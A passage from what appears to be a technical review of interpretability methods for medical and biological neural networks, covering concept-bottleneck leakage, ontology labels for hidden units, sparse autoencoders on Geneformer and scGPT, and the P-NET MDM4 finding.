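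Joint training with a missing concept produced a stronger effect. The label was "yes" if at least two of three numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had named units for only two of the numbers. A network given the true signs of those two reached an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, so its two units must have carried information about the third number. Either unit alone predicted the third number's sign with an AUC of about 0.75, whereas a unit that represented only its named concept would have scored 0.5. Missing concepts are likely in medicine, because a list of concepts rarely includes everything that helps predict a disease.

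Ordinary accuracy figures don't reveal leakage, because accurate concepts can leak too. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) makes this point and proposes a test for a whole bottleneck. The test ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the diagnosis, then tries to predict the diagnosis from the least relevant ones. If the model's concept outputs predict it better than the true values do, they leak. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) instead measures how much the concept probabilities add to a prediction once the yes-or-no answers are known. Both tests need data labeled with the true concept values.

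### Remedies and their costs

**Binary concepts.** Rounding 0.61 and 0.64 to 1 erases the code. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) likewise traces leakage to unrounded outputs. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) rules out leakage by definition when the concept units train separately and pass on only binary values. Mahinpei and colleagues disagree, because they found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured more about the data than expected. A unit's mistakes can also leak information. If it wrongly marks nodules as present mainly in patients with cancer, its yes-or-no outputs carry information about cancer that the true concept doesn't. Rounding therefore removes most, but not all, of the room for a code. It also prevents the diagnosis layer from distinguishing a doubtful nodule at 0.51 from an obvious one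 at 0.99.

**Separate training.** Sequential training does not reward the units for encoding the outcome, but leakage still occurred in the odd-or-even experiment, which used this method. Independent training should protect better, since the diagnosis layer learns from the recorded concepts instead of the units' decimal values. However, it can reduce accuracy. In Koh and colleagues' results for knees, the error was 0.435 with independent training and 0.418 with joint training, a small difference. For birds, the error rate was 24.0% with independent training and 19.9% with joint training.

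An extra unnamed unit could carry whatever the named concepts miss, so that each named unit represents only its own concept. When Mahinpei and colleagues added one to their network that was missing a concept, it didn't reliably learn that concept and sometimes picked up information about the named ones. Even if it had worked, part of every diagnosis would have passed through a unit that no one could explain. Forcing the units to be uncorrelated didn't solve the problem either, because two uncorrelated quantities can still share information. Blocking all information outside the named concepts can also substantially reduce accuracy, according to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*.

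In an intervention test, researchers replace the units' outputs with the true concepts and see whether the diagnosis improves. The nodule unit would fail this test badly. But the simulation in *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* replaced only values on the wrong side of the threshold, which would have left 0.61 and 0.64 unchanged. A gain in AUC after such corrections therefore doesn't rule out leakage. Replacing every value is a stricter test, but it requires complete concept labels for the test patients.

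*TRACE* combines several of these precautions. Its final classifier receives no image features from outside the bottleneck. However, it receives each concept as both a named value and a list of learned numbers, and the list may carry information beyond the named concept.

### GenePheno: a bottleneck of GO terms

An ontology can supply the concepts for a bottleneck. *GenePheno* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) predicts which abnormalities follow when a gene is disabled. The network takes as input the gene's DNA sequence and its specific Gene Ontology (GO) annotations. Units in the second-to-last layer learn to predict general GO terms, two steps below the root of the ontology. The weights from these units to the output link each term to each abnormality. One of the four datasets covers 4,332 human genes and 4,105 abnormalities from the Human Phenotype Ontology.

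GenePheno's AUC on this dataset was 0.714, compared with 0.682 without the loss that trains the GO units. On mouse data, the figures were 0.679 and 0.647, and results were also better with the loss on the other two datasets. Supervising the units seems to have helped prediction, but the team used a single random seed, so it isn't clear how much the gains would vary between runs.

The GO units have an unusually easy task because the network's input includes each gene's specific annotations, and Yan and colleagues obtain the general terms by following the links upwards from those same annotations. A unit can therefore learn much of its concept by mapping the input terms to their ancestors, without learning anything about function from the DNA. The predictions also depend heavily on the annotations, and the AUC on the human data fell to 0.566 without them. For a gene with no annotations, the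 network receives random numbers in their place.

As evidence that the bottleneck reveals mechanisms, the paper presents selected weights that agree with the literature. For example, "cytokine production" has a strong link to inflammation of the large intestine, and "postsynapse" to weakness of the muscles along the spine. These links are plausible, but "maintenance of location" and a defect in the wall of the aorta are a looser match, and the team selected the examples from thousands of possible pairs. The paper doesn't report either of the two checks that a bottleneck makes possible, which are measuring how accurately the GO units predict their own terms and testing how the predicted abnormalities change when someone corrects a term.

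### Concepts from radiology reports

Hospitals already write down many medical concepts in their reports. Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*, used a language model to extract 376,194 short observations from CT reports. Their system, ACT, trained on scans and reports from 38,317 patients. It gives no unit to any observation. Each phrase $j$ has a fixed direction $e_j$, a list of 5,120 numbers that represents its meaning, and ACT describes a scan $x$ by

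$$h(x) = \text{normalise}\Big(\sum_j s_j(x)\, e_j\Big)$$

where $s_j(x)$ is the similarity between the scan and the phrase. A linear layer then predicts diagnoses from $h(x)$. To explain a diagnosis, the team looks for the phrases whose directions agree best with that layer's weights.

Wu and colleagues tested ACT on 221 diagnoses from the records of patients who had a CT scan of the lung arteries. The mean AUC was 0.709, compared with 0.662 for CT-CLIP, an earlier model. The two models differ in training data and representation size, so, as the team acknowledges, the phrases may not have caused the improvement. The comparison also doesn't show how accurate ACT would be without the phrases.

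The team did test how well ACT's underlying image model recognises findings. Across 18 chest findings, the mean AUC was 0.749 on patients from the same source as some of the training data and 0.689 at another institution. The score for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces, rose with the size of the affected area, with a correlation of 0.58. The correlation for lung nodules was only 0.17.

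The explanations were often medically wrong, and ACT's design made this visible. A phrase about calcium deposits in the aorta and coronary arteries ranked first for 20 diagnoses, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depression. Calcium deposits become more common with age, so the model may have been estimating how old or generally unwell a patient was. Wu and colleagues say that their audit describes the model as a whole and doesn't prove that it used such a shortcut for any particular patient.

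They then restricted each diagnosis to phrases that fit it clinically and retrained the linear layer. Across 86 diagnoses, the mean AUC was 0.751, compared with 0.741 for the full set, though the AUC fell for 31 of them. The typical restricted set had 1,744 phrases, less than 0.5% of the total. The team concludes that a model can use better evidence and still predict accurately.

The work on leakage suggests a less encouraging explanation, that the similarities carry information the phrases don't describe. They are unrounded and all come from the same 768 numbers that the image model computes for a scan. Similarities to 1,744 phrases could preserve much of what those numbers contain, including signs of age, even if every phrase is about the lungs. Many phrases are near-duplicates, so it's hard to say how much would survive. Repeating the experiment with the same number of randomly chosen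 phrases would help to separate the two explanations. If random phrases predicted equally well, readers could infer little about the evidence behind the prediction from the clinical wording of the restricted set.

### Pulling a layer towards a concept

A softer method leaves all the units unnamed and pulls a layer's activations towards directions that represent concepts. Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025) describe their version, LCRReg, in *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*. They tested it on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease whose early signs include microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the retina's blood vessels.

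The team made 128 pairs of images. They cut lesions out of annotated images and pasted them onto images of healthy eyes. For comparison, they pasted patches of healthy tissue onto copies of the same healthy images, so that both images in a pair were edited and differed mainly in the lesion. A simple classifier then found the boundary between the two groups in the network's activations, and the direction perpendicular to it became the concept direction.

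During training, LCRReg adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$1 - \cos(h,\, \hat{h})$$

where $h$ is the layer's list of activations and $\hat{h}$ is its projection onto the concept directions. With two units and a single concept direction of (1, 0), activations of (3, 4) have the projection (3, 0). The cosine of the angle between them is 3/5 = 0.6, so the penalty is 0.4. If training moves the activations to (4, 3), the penalty drops to 0.2. Activations of (−4, 3) have the same penalty, so a healthy eye can lie on the opposite side, and the main training images need no concept labels.

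Corbetta and colleagues trained on one set of retinal images and tested on five others. LCRReg raised average balanced accuracy on the outside sets from 57.2% to 58.3%, where guessing gives 50%. On images from the original source, accuracy fell from 96.8% to 94.7%. The improvement on outside images was statistically significant, but the network was still far too inaccurate on them for clinical use. A bottleneck added after training, with an extra component to recover what its concepts missed, reached 59.8%, and combining it with LCRReg gave 61.2%.

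The penalty helped more when the team added artificial marks to the training images that revealed the diagnosis, then swapped the marks in the test images. But it helped only with settings borrowed from a toy dataset. Settings tuned on the marked images did little, because tuning favored networks that used the marks. A hospital that doesn't know about a shortcut in its own data would have the same problem.

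To reduce leakage, the team also designed a version that trained the model on the diagnosis, then on the concept alone, and finally retrained only the layers above the concept. On the toy dataset, this version did significantly worse than applying the penalty throughout training.

### What supervision secures, and the labels it needs

With supervision, unlike wiring, researchers can measure the error rate for each concept on patients the model hasn't seen. But supervision doesn't determine how the diagnosis layer uses the concepts. In *Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pang, Ke and colleagues (2024) therefore trained the model to rely most on the concepts that clinicians consider important. The model then did better on blood-cell and skin images from new sources. However, when a model has been trained to match clinicians' judgments of importance, the match isn't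 independent evidence that it has learned sound medicine.

Supervision requires concept labels. Grading ten concepts for each of the 36,369 knee data points takes about 364,000 labels. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* reduces this number by using overall statistics about the concepts, but those statistics may come from earlier annotations. LCRReg needs only a small set of examples, but someone has to outline the lesions in them. The concept direction was close to useless when the team took the lesions for each example from a single source image, and much better when they used ten.

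*PA-MIL* (Yang, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses no concept labels. Its model classifies cancers from microscope images through units named after features such as keratinisation. The model learns these features from text descriptions and from a second network, whose input is the activity of genes related to each feature. But the second network is trained only on the type of cancer, so its feature scores contain information about the outcome, and the image model learns to copy them. Yang and colleagues normalise the scores to limit this leakage, but the decimals of the normalised scores can still encode information about the cancer type.

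Labels are hardest to get for the biological processes that units in gene-based models are named after. A radiologist can grade a bone spur, and GO's curators have recorded the functions of many genes, but hospitals don't record how active protein phosphorylation is in each patient's tumour. Without those measurements, researchers can't train or test a unit for that process the way Koh and colleagues did for features of the knee.

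## Can the hidden units of an ordinary network be labelled with ontology terms?

Researchers can also train an ordinary network and then search an ontology for terms that fit its hidden units. This requires no concept labels during training and doesn't affect accuracy, because the network stays the same. But nothing in the training makes units match ontology terms, so a unit may have no good match, and a search through thousands of terms will usually find one that appears to fit even then.

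### Finding the terms that a unit's genes share

Hanczar and colleagues labelled their cancer network in three steps. First, they chose which units to label. They averaged each unit's LRP score over the patients whom the network classified as having cancer, then used a statistical test to pick out units with averages unusually far from zero. This left 20 units in the first hidden layer, 7 in the second and 3 in the third. The team also found that the network's predictions for two patients could depend on very different units even when the predicted class was the same, so the averages hide a lot of variation.

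Second, they ran LRP again for each chosen unit, starting from the unit's activation instead of the network's output. This divides the activation among the probes. The probes with the most extreme shares give a list of genes, which had 593 entries for unit 26 in the first layer.

The third step is called enrichment analysis. It tests whether the list contains more genes from a GO term than a random list of the same length would. The probability of an overlap at least as large as the observed one is

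$$P(t \ge T) = \sum_{t=T}^{M} \frac{\binom{K}{t}\binom{N-K}{M-t}}{\binom{N}{M}}$$

where $N$ is the number of genes in the dataset, $K$ the number that belong to the term, $M$ the length of the list, and $T$ the number of genes in both. The symbol $\binom{K}{t}$ stands for the number of ways to choose $t$ genes from $K$.

Suppose a dataset has 20 genes, 5 of which belong to "DNA repair". A unit's list has 4 genes, 3 of them repair genes, whereas a random list would contain one on average. Of the 4,845 possible lists of 4 genes, 10 × 15 = 150 contain exactly three repair genes and 5 contain four. The probability of getting at least three by chance is therefore 155/4,845, or 0.032. Hanczar and colleagues accepted any term with a probability below 0.05, so "DNA repair" would become a label for this unit.

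The result depends on which genes count as the background. If the dataset also had 80 genes that are never active in this tissue, and so could never appear on the list, the probability of the same overlap would be 130 times lower, at 0.00024. The label would then look more convincing even though the unit was the same.

Testing 1,000 unrelated terms at a threshold of 0.05 could produce about 50 matches by chance. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00005 here. Hanczar and colleagues used this correction to choose the units but do not describe any correction for the number of terms tested.

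Unit 26 is the clearest case. Its top terms were "mitotic cell cycle process" and "mitotic cell cycle", and the other leading GO terms all concerned cell division or copying DNA. These matches agree, but they aren't independent evidence, because related terms share many genes. The unit's KEGG pathways were more mixed, and included both the cell cycle and adipocytokine signalling, which involves signals from fat tissue.

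Unit 183 in the second layer received different names from the two databases. Its top GO term was "regulation of chromosome segregation", while its only KEGG pathway was base excision repair. The team reasonably connects both to cell division, but a physician shown only one name would understand the unit differently depending on the database.

These labels also don't indicate the direction of a gene's effect, because the gene list includes both probes that raised the unit's activation and probes that lowered it. A unit labelled "mitotic cell cycle" might respond to dividing cells, or to a pattern in which some cell-cycle genes are high and others low. One way to find out is to use the label to predict which new samples should activate the unit, then check whether they do.

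### Concept induction

Concept induction includes such a check. In this method from formal logic, a program called a reasoner takes positive examples, negative examples and an ontology, and looks for a description that fits all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) used it to name hidden units, with photographs as the examples. The same group refined the method later that year in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*.

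Their network sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens, streets and skyscrapers. The layer before the output has 64 units. The team gave the network 1,370 photographs in which people had already annotated the objects, but never gave it the annotations.

For each unit, the team found the highest activation in any photograph. For unit 1, this was 10.90. Photographs that reached at least 80% of that value (8.72) became the positive examples, and those at or below 20% (2.18) became the negative ones. The reasoner looked up the annotated objects in a hierarchy of about 2 million classes taken from Wikipedia and searched for the class, or pair of classes, that best separated the two groups. It ranked the candidates by coverage:

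$$\text{coverage}(E) = \frac{|Z_1| + |Z_2|}{|P \cup N|}$$

$P$ and $N$ are the sets of positive and negative examples. $Z_1$ is the set of positive examples that description $E$ fits, and $Z_2$ is the set of negative examples that it doesn't fit. The best description for unit 1 was "crosswalk", with a coverage of 0.994.

Even an irrelevant label can have high coverage when few photographs activate a unit. With 10 positive and 490 negative examples, a label that fits 9 of the positives and 5 of the negatives has a coverage of (9 + 485)/500 = 0.988. The label "giraffe", which fits no photograph in either group, would have a coverage of 490/500 = 0.98. This may explain why the label "plank, casserole" had a coverage of 0.998 for one unit, although only 3.8% of new images found with those words activated the unit.

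Another problem is that several labels can fit one unit almost equally well. For unit 1, "bushes" had a coverage of 0.993, just behind "crosswalk", and 48% of new images of bushes activated the unit. In the first version of the method, the reasoner's 50 best descriptions for one unit reduced to 15 words, including floor, window, ceiling, chair and lamp. That unit seems to respond to furnished rooms in general, which none of those words conveys by itself.

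### Testing the labels on new images

To test the label "crosswalk" for unit 1, Dalal and colleagues collected 233 new images by searching Google for the word. Of the 186 used in a first test, 165 (88.7%) activated the unit, compared with 28.9% of the images found with other units' labels. The team considered a label confirmed if at least 80% of its images activated the unit, and 20 of the 64 units passed. They then used the remaining images to check whether each of these units responded more strongly to images for its own label than to images for other labels. The difference was statistically significant for 19 of the 20, all except "building".

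The paper probably used a looser threshold than the 80% it states. It defines activation as reaching 80% of a unit's maximum, which is 8.72 for unit 1. It reports that 91.5% of the crosswalk images in the second test did so, but their median activation was 4.13, so at least half fell far short. For images found with other labels, the median is zero whenever fewer than half count as activating the unit, and above zero whenever more than half do. We would see this pattern if any activation above zero had been counted. A confirmed label would then mean only that the unit is at least slightly active for most images of the concept.

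Many units are also slightly active for most other images. Suppose 10 of 100 photographs show a crosswalk. Unit 1 would be active for about 9 of those and 26 of the other 90, so about a quarter of the photographs that activate it would show a crosswalk. The label "central reservation" (the strip that divides a highway) passed both tests, but its unit was active for 95.5% of the label's own images and 85.0% of the others. If 10% of photographs showed a central reservation, activation of this unit would raise the probability of one from 10% to about 11%. The strength of this unit's activation is more informative, with a median of 8.08 for the label's own images and 3.60 for the others.

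In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) compared concept induction with two other sources of labels for the same 64 units. The first, CLIP-Dissect, uses a model trained on images and text to choose from 20,000 common English words. The second was GPT-4, a large language model, which they gave lists of the objects in the positive and negative photographs and asked to name the difference.

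| Source of labels | Units with a confirmed label | Of these, statistically significant | Different labels confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 25 | 14 |

The paper emphasises that concept induction produced the most distinct labels, but GPT-4 produced a confirmed label for more units. Concept induction has the advantage that anyone can retrace how the reasoner reached a label, which isn't possible with the other two methods.

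The method also works on other data. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, applied it to a different network and collection of scenes. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 units, and 29 of these also passed the significance test. But six of the 32 units are labelled "snowy mountain" and two are labelled "skyscraper", which are both among the ten scenes that the network learned to recognise. These labels are probably accurate, but they explain little because they only name the network's possible outputs.

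All four papers used everyday scenes, and none tested a medical network. Dalal and colleagues argue that an ontology would suit medicine better than a list of common English words, which lacks the detail a diagnosis requires. A medical version would need scans annotated with findings instead of household objects. Phrases from radiology reports, like those Wu and colleagues extracted for ACT, might supply these annotations. The test on new images would be harder to reproduce, since a hospital can't use a search engine to collect 200 new scans of a rare finding.

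### Units that track diagnosis codes

Patient records are often already labelled with ICD codes. Knauer and Rodner (2026) used these codes to search for units that respond to a single diagnosis. Their title, *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, refers to an old idea in neuroscience, a brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

Knauer and Rodner studied TabPFN, a large network pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. From 64 facts known when a patient arrives at an emergency department, such as heart rate and recent hospital visits, it predicted four outcomes: death in hospital, transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, either of these (a "critical outcome"), and admission to hospital. Its AUC ranged from 0.79 to 0.88. They then compared the activations of TabPFN's 2,304 units with each visit's ICD codes at three levels of detail: 24 broad categories, 1,239 narrower ones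 such as "shock", and 5,684 specific codes such as "cardiogenic shock".

They calculated the mutual information between every unit and every code and used it to rank the units for each code. A unit's score is its surprisal, which is high if few units rank as well:

$$\text{surprisal}_{ij} = -\ln\left(\text{share of units with at least as much information about code } j \text{ as unit } i\right)$$

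Unit 113 in the last layer had a surprisal of 6.13 for congenital malformations in the model that predicted transfer to intensive care. This corresponds to fifth place, since −ln(5/2,304) = 6.13. The second measure, selectivity, is the share of a unit's total surprisal that belongs to one code:

$$\text{selectivity}_{ij} = \frac{\text{surprisal}_{ij}}{\sum_c \text{surprisal}_{ic}}$$

A selectivity of 1 would mean the unit stands out for one code and ranks last for all the others. Unit 113 reached 0.73, so its surprisals for all the other codes at that level add up to only about 2.3.

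The p-value for selectivity assumes that a unit's surprisals for different codes are independent random numbers. With $C$ codes, the probability of a selectivity of at least $s$ is $(1-s)^{C-1}$. For 20 codes and a selectivity of 0.6, this is 0.4¹⁹, or about 0.00000003. Because the search applies two measures to every pair of 2,304 units and 20 codes, Knauer and Rodner multiply the p-value by 2 × 2,304 × 20 = 92,160, which gives about 0.003. Surprisal alone could never be significant after this correction, because even the top-ranked unit's p-value of 1/2,304 would rise far above 1.

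For each outcome, they selected the unit that best combined the two measures (the ranks follow from the published surprisals):

| Predicted outcome | Category of code | Rank among 2,304 units | Selectivity | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | Congenital malformations | 5 | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
| Admission to hospital | Transport accidents | 7 | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 7 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
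| Critical outcome | Transport accidents | 1 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The best unit was significant for only two of the four outcomes, and most units in the network were neither salient nor selective. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge finding no grandmother cells. They also point out that the test assumes independent units and independent codes, and that neither assumption really holds.

Another weakness of ranks is that every code has a top-ranked unit, even if no unit carries much information about that code, so the top unit for a rare diagnosis may rank first only because of noise. Knauer and Rodner suggest that the unit for transport accidents and hospital admission may represent signs of a chest injury, since low oxygen saturation and triage severity were among the three inputs most closely related to it. But the first of the three was the number of hospital stays in the past three months, which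 suggests long-term illness more than a transport accident.

In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) improved both the measures and the test. They define saliency as the mutual information itself, rescaled from 0 to 1, so that a weak association gets a low score even if no other unit does better. Selectivity is now a code's share of the unit's total saliency. They also left out the narrower categories and specific codes that occurred fewer than 100 times.

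The significance test randomly shuffles diagnoses between patients, so that one patient's activations go with another patient's codes, and recalculates the scores. Each patient's codes stay together, which preserves the hierarchy, so anyone with "cardiogenic shock" still has "shock". After many shuffles, the p-value is the share in which the shuffled score equals or exceeds the real one, with a correction for the number of pairs.

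Fewer than 1% of the units passed, which is at most 46 of the 4,608 in TabPFN's newer version (24 layers of 192 units). The best pairs of unit and code included depressive episodes, heart failure, obesity, cancer and disorders of fluid balance, but not congenital malformations or transport accidents. The two studies used different versions of TabPFN and different samples of patients, so we can't tell how much of the change comes from the new measure. The change is still a reason not to rely on the first study's labels.

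Some of the labelled units may mostly pass on a column of the input table. For example, one of the best units for disorders of fluid and electrolyte balance is in the network's first layer, and the table already has a column for such disorders. Knauer and colleagues note that the unit is less closely related to volume depletion, which belongs to the same column, and they take this as a sign that the unit distinguishes conditions that the column combines.

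### Superposition

One reason so few units match a single code may be that networks store each concept as a pattern across several units, with each unit taking part in several patterns. This arrangement, called superposition, lets a layer hold more concepts than it has units.

For example, a layer with two units can store three concepts as three directions, 120 degrees apart:

- cell division: (1, 0)
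- inflammation: (−0.5, 0.87)
- fat metabolism: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a concept, we multiply each activation by the matching number in the concept's direction, add the results, and replace a negative total with zero. If only cell division is present, the activations are (1, 0). The reading is then 1 for cell division and 0 for the other two concepts, whose totals are both −0.5. The layer has stored the concept correctly, but the first unit contributes to all three concepts, so none of their names would be an accurate label for it.

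The scheme works as long as few concepts are present at once. If cell division and inflammation occur together, their activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each concept gives a reading of 0.5 instead of 1. With many concepts present, the readings would become useless. Superposition therefore suits concepts that are usually absent, such as most diagnoses and many cell processes.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

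If a layer stores concepts in superposition, directions in its activation space are better candidates for labels than individual units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network used to look for these directions. It rewrites the layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, each with its own direction.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, used a type called TopK. It first calculates a value for every feature from the layer's activations $x$:

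$$h = W_{\text{enc}}(x - \mu) + b$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the activations, and $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $b$ are weights and biases that the autoencoder learns. It then keeps the 32 largest values in $h$, sets the rest to zero, and uses the result, $h_{\text{sparse}}$, to reconstruct the activations:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, h_{\text{sparse}} + \mu$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions of the features. The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction:

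$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2$$

With the three directions above, averages of zero and only one active feature allowed instead of 32, activations of (0.9, 0.1) would give "cell division" a value of 0.9. The reconstruction would be (0.9, 0), and the loss would be 0.1² = 0.01. TopK limits the number of active features directly, while other sparse autoencoders keep it low with an L1 penalty.

Like the hidden units of an ordinary network, the features come without labels, and researchers have to find the labels in the same way.

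### The atlas of Geneformer and scGPT

Kendiukhov trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of two large networks, Geneformer and scGPT, each of which had learned from the gene activity of about 30 million single cells or more. Both are general models of cells, and the study doesn't use them to diagnose patients. Geneformer has 18 layers with 1,152 activations for each gene in a cell, and scGPT has 12 layers with 512. Each autoencoder has four times as many features as its layer has activations. The resulting atlas leaves out features that never became active and contains 82,525 features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT, over 107,000 in total.

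To label a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes for which it was most active on average and tested them for overlap with five databases, including GO, KEGG and Reactome. For example, one feature in Geneformer's first layer was most active for genes such as MCM4, MCM6 and RAD51, and was labelled "DNA replication / repair". At least one entry matched 52.4% of Geneformer's features and 31.0% of scGPT's. The rate in individual layers ranged from 29% to 59%. Geneformer's rate was highest in the first layer, fell to 45% in the ninth, and rose to 56% in the twelfth before declining again.

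The number of features is weaker evidence of superposition than it seems. Kendiukhov writes that Geneformer represents at least 82,525 concepts in 1,152 dimensions, a ratio of more than 70, but this total combines 18 layers that each have their own 1,152 dimensions. Within a layer, the ratio is about four, because he chose a dictionary four times the size of the layer. The total can also count the same biological concept more than once, since each layer can represent it with a different direction.

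He also reports that 99.8% of the features are invisible to singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method for finding the main directions of variation. The comparison used 50 SVD directions per layer and counted a feature as visible only if it closely matched one of them. Since the features in a layer point in nearly separate directions, each SVD direction can match about two features at most. Roughly 98% of a layer's 4,608 features would therefore have failed to match, regardless of what the network had learned.

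### How many matches would chance produce?

The study doesn't report a match rate for random or shuffled gene lists, so we can only roughly estimate how often they would match by chance. Kendiukhov corrected for multiple tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which is designed to keep the share of matches that are false below 5%. If he applied it to each feature separately, at most about 5% of random gene lists should match anything, which is far below the observed rates.

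However, a random list is too easy a baseline. Genes that work in the same process tend to be active together, so any method that groups genes by activity will find many known processes. The result also depends on the background used in the overlap test, which the paper doesn't specify. A typical cell in the Geneformer data had about 2,000 active genes, many of them presumably involved in basic tasks such as making proteins. If the background was the whole genome, even 20 genes picked at random from the active ones might match such a task. A stricter baseline would apply the same procedure to groups of co-active genes from the raw data, or to an untrained copy of the network.

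The autoencoders also account for only 77–85% of the variation in Geneformer's activations and 86–94% in scGPT's. The unexplained variation and the unmatched features together leave a large part of both networks without a biological label.

Kendiukhov tested whether labelled features affect the network's output. He set each of 50 well-annotated features in one Geneformer layer to zero and measured the ratio of the change in predictions for the genes in the feature's label to the change for all other genes. The median ratio was 2.36, and the ratio was above 10 for six features. The features therefore contribute to the output, but some of the difference is expected because the label comes from the genes for which the feature is most active, and removing a feature has the most effect where it was active. In scGPT, the median ratio was 0.98, so there was no sign of a specific effect. Kendiukhov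 attributes this to the test's use of the same placeholder value for every gene's activity.

### The test for regulatory logic

A feature can group the genes of a process without representing how the process works. Some genes produce transcription factors, proteins that turn other genes up or down. Kendiukhov asked whether Geneformer had learned which transcription factor controls which genes, or only which genes tend to be active together.

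He used published data from K562 cells, a leukaemia cell line, in which researchers had reduced the activity of one gene at a time using CRISPRi. The test covered 100 of these genes, 48 of which produce transcription factors with known targets in the TRRUST database. For each gene, he passed 20 altered cells through Geneformer and looked for features whose activations differed from those in unaltered cells. If Geneformer had learned which genes a transcription factor controls, the features that changed should contain unusually many of its known targets.

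Turning down a gene changed at least one feature in 92 of the 100 cases, so Geneformer's activations do reflect that something happened to the cell. But the features matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors, or 6.2%, which is below Kendiukhov's success criterion of 30%.

He then tested whether the low number resulted from training the autoencoder on a single type of cell. With new autoencoders trained on a mixture of K562 cells and cells from the immune system, kidney and lung, the number rose to 5 of 48 (10.4%). None of the original three was among them.

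Chance alone would give roughly these numbers, so neither result is clear evidence that Geneformer has learned any gene regulation. If each of the 48 tests had a 5% probability of a false match, we'd expect 2.4 false matches. Three or more would occur 43% of the time, and five or more 9% of the time. These figures are approximate, because the paper reports no shuffled baseline here either, and several features can count towards a single transcription factor.

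Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer rather than in the autoencoders, but the evidence for this is weaker. On average, only 2.5 features changed per gene, and TRRUST lists only a fraction of the real targets, so the test could easily miss regulation that the network represents. Running the same test on the raw gene activity of the altered cells would help. If the known targets don't stand out there either, 20 cells are too few to judge Geneformer by. He also didn't run the test on scGPT.

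However, the result fits an earlier study by Kendiukhov, which found that the attention weights of both networks reflect which genes are active together rather than which genes regulate others. This limits how a physician could use such a label. If the "DNA replication" feature is strongly active in a tumour sample, the physician can infer that a group of replication genes is active there, but the label gives no reason to expect that the network can predict the effect of a drug that targets one of their regulators.

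## What have ontology-based explanations revealed about disease?

Researchers have tested only a few ontology-based explanations in the laboratory. The best-known come from ontology-constrained networks for cancer: P-NET, DrugCell, and a successor to DrugCell for a class of breast cancer drugs. Before crediting such a network with a discovery, we need to know what it ranked highly, whether biologists already knew about that result, and whether anyone tested it outside the model.

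### P-NET and MDM4

P-NET's predictions of castration-resistant prostate cancer depended more on changes in gene copy number than on mutations. The high-ranking pathway units included cell-cycle checkpoints, the tagging of proteins with ubiquitin and SUMO, and gene regulation by TP53 and RUNX2. In the gene layer, Elmarakeby and colleagues drew attention to these genes:

| Highly ranked gene | Already known? | Laboratory test in the study |
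|---|---|---|
| AR, mainly through extra copies | Yes, as a driver of advanced disease | None |
| TP53, mainly through mutations | Yes | Only as a way to group cell lines in a drug test |
| PTEN, mainly through loss | Yes | None |
| RB1 | Yes | None |
| MDM4 | Known to block p53, but its role in treatment resistance was unclear | Gene knockout, a drug, and data from an earlier screen |
| FGFR1, NOTCH1, PDGFA | Less expected | No experiment on these genes described |

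The AR gene encodes the androgen receptor, through which male hormones drive prostate tumours. This role was already known, so AR's appearance in the ranking was not a new finding, though its absence would have been worrying.

High-ranking units in several pathway layers concerned TP53, the gene for p53, a protein that can stop damaged cells from dividing. The team traced these units to TP53 and MDM2, which earlier studies had linked to the progression of prostate cancer, and to MDM4, whose protein blocks p53. Extra copies of MDM4 might therefore disable p53 in a tumour whose TP53 gene is intact. The pathway layers were useful because they suggested a mechanism to test.

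However, simply counting alterations one gene at a time, without any network, would also have flagged MDM4, though probably along with many other genes. Resistant tumours were more likely than primary ones to have many extra copies of MDM4 (chi-squared = 40.8, p ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰). The p-value is still only about 5 × 10⁻⁶ after multiplying by P-NET's 27,687 inputs to correct for testing each one.

The laboratory evidence comes from three experiments. In the first, published before P-NET, LNCaP prostate cancer cells overproduced one gene at a time while growing for 25 days with enzalutamide, a drug that blocks the androgen receptor. The screen covered 17,255 gene sequences. Overproducing MDM4 made the cells more resistant than did any other hit the team highlighted. These data are independent of P-NET, but they mean the link between MDM4 and resistance could already be found before P-NET.

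For the second, the team disabled MDM4 with CRISPR, a tool that cuts a chosen gene. After 12 days, the viability of four prostate cancer cell lines was about 50–80% lower than in controls. All four lines have an intact TP53 gene, and at least three are LNCaP or variants of it.

The last experiment used RO-5963, a drug that blocks the MDM4 protein. Five cell lines with intact TP53 were more sensitive to it than three with mutated TP53, as the proposed mechanism predicts. But RO-5963 also blocks MDM2, so this result can't be attributed to MDM4 alone.

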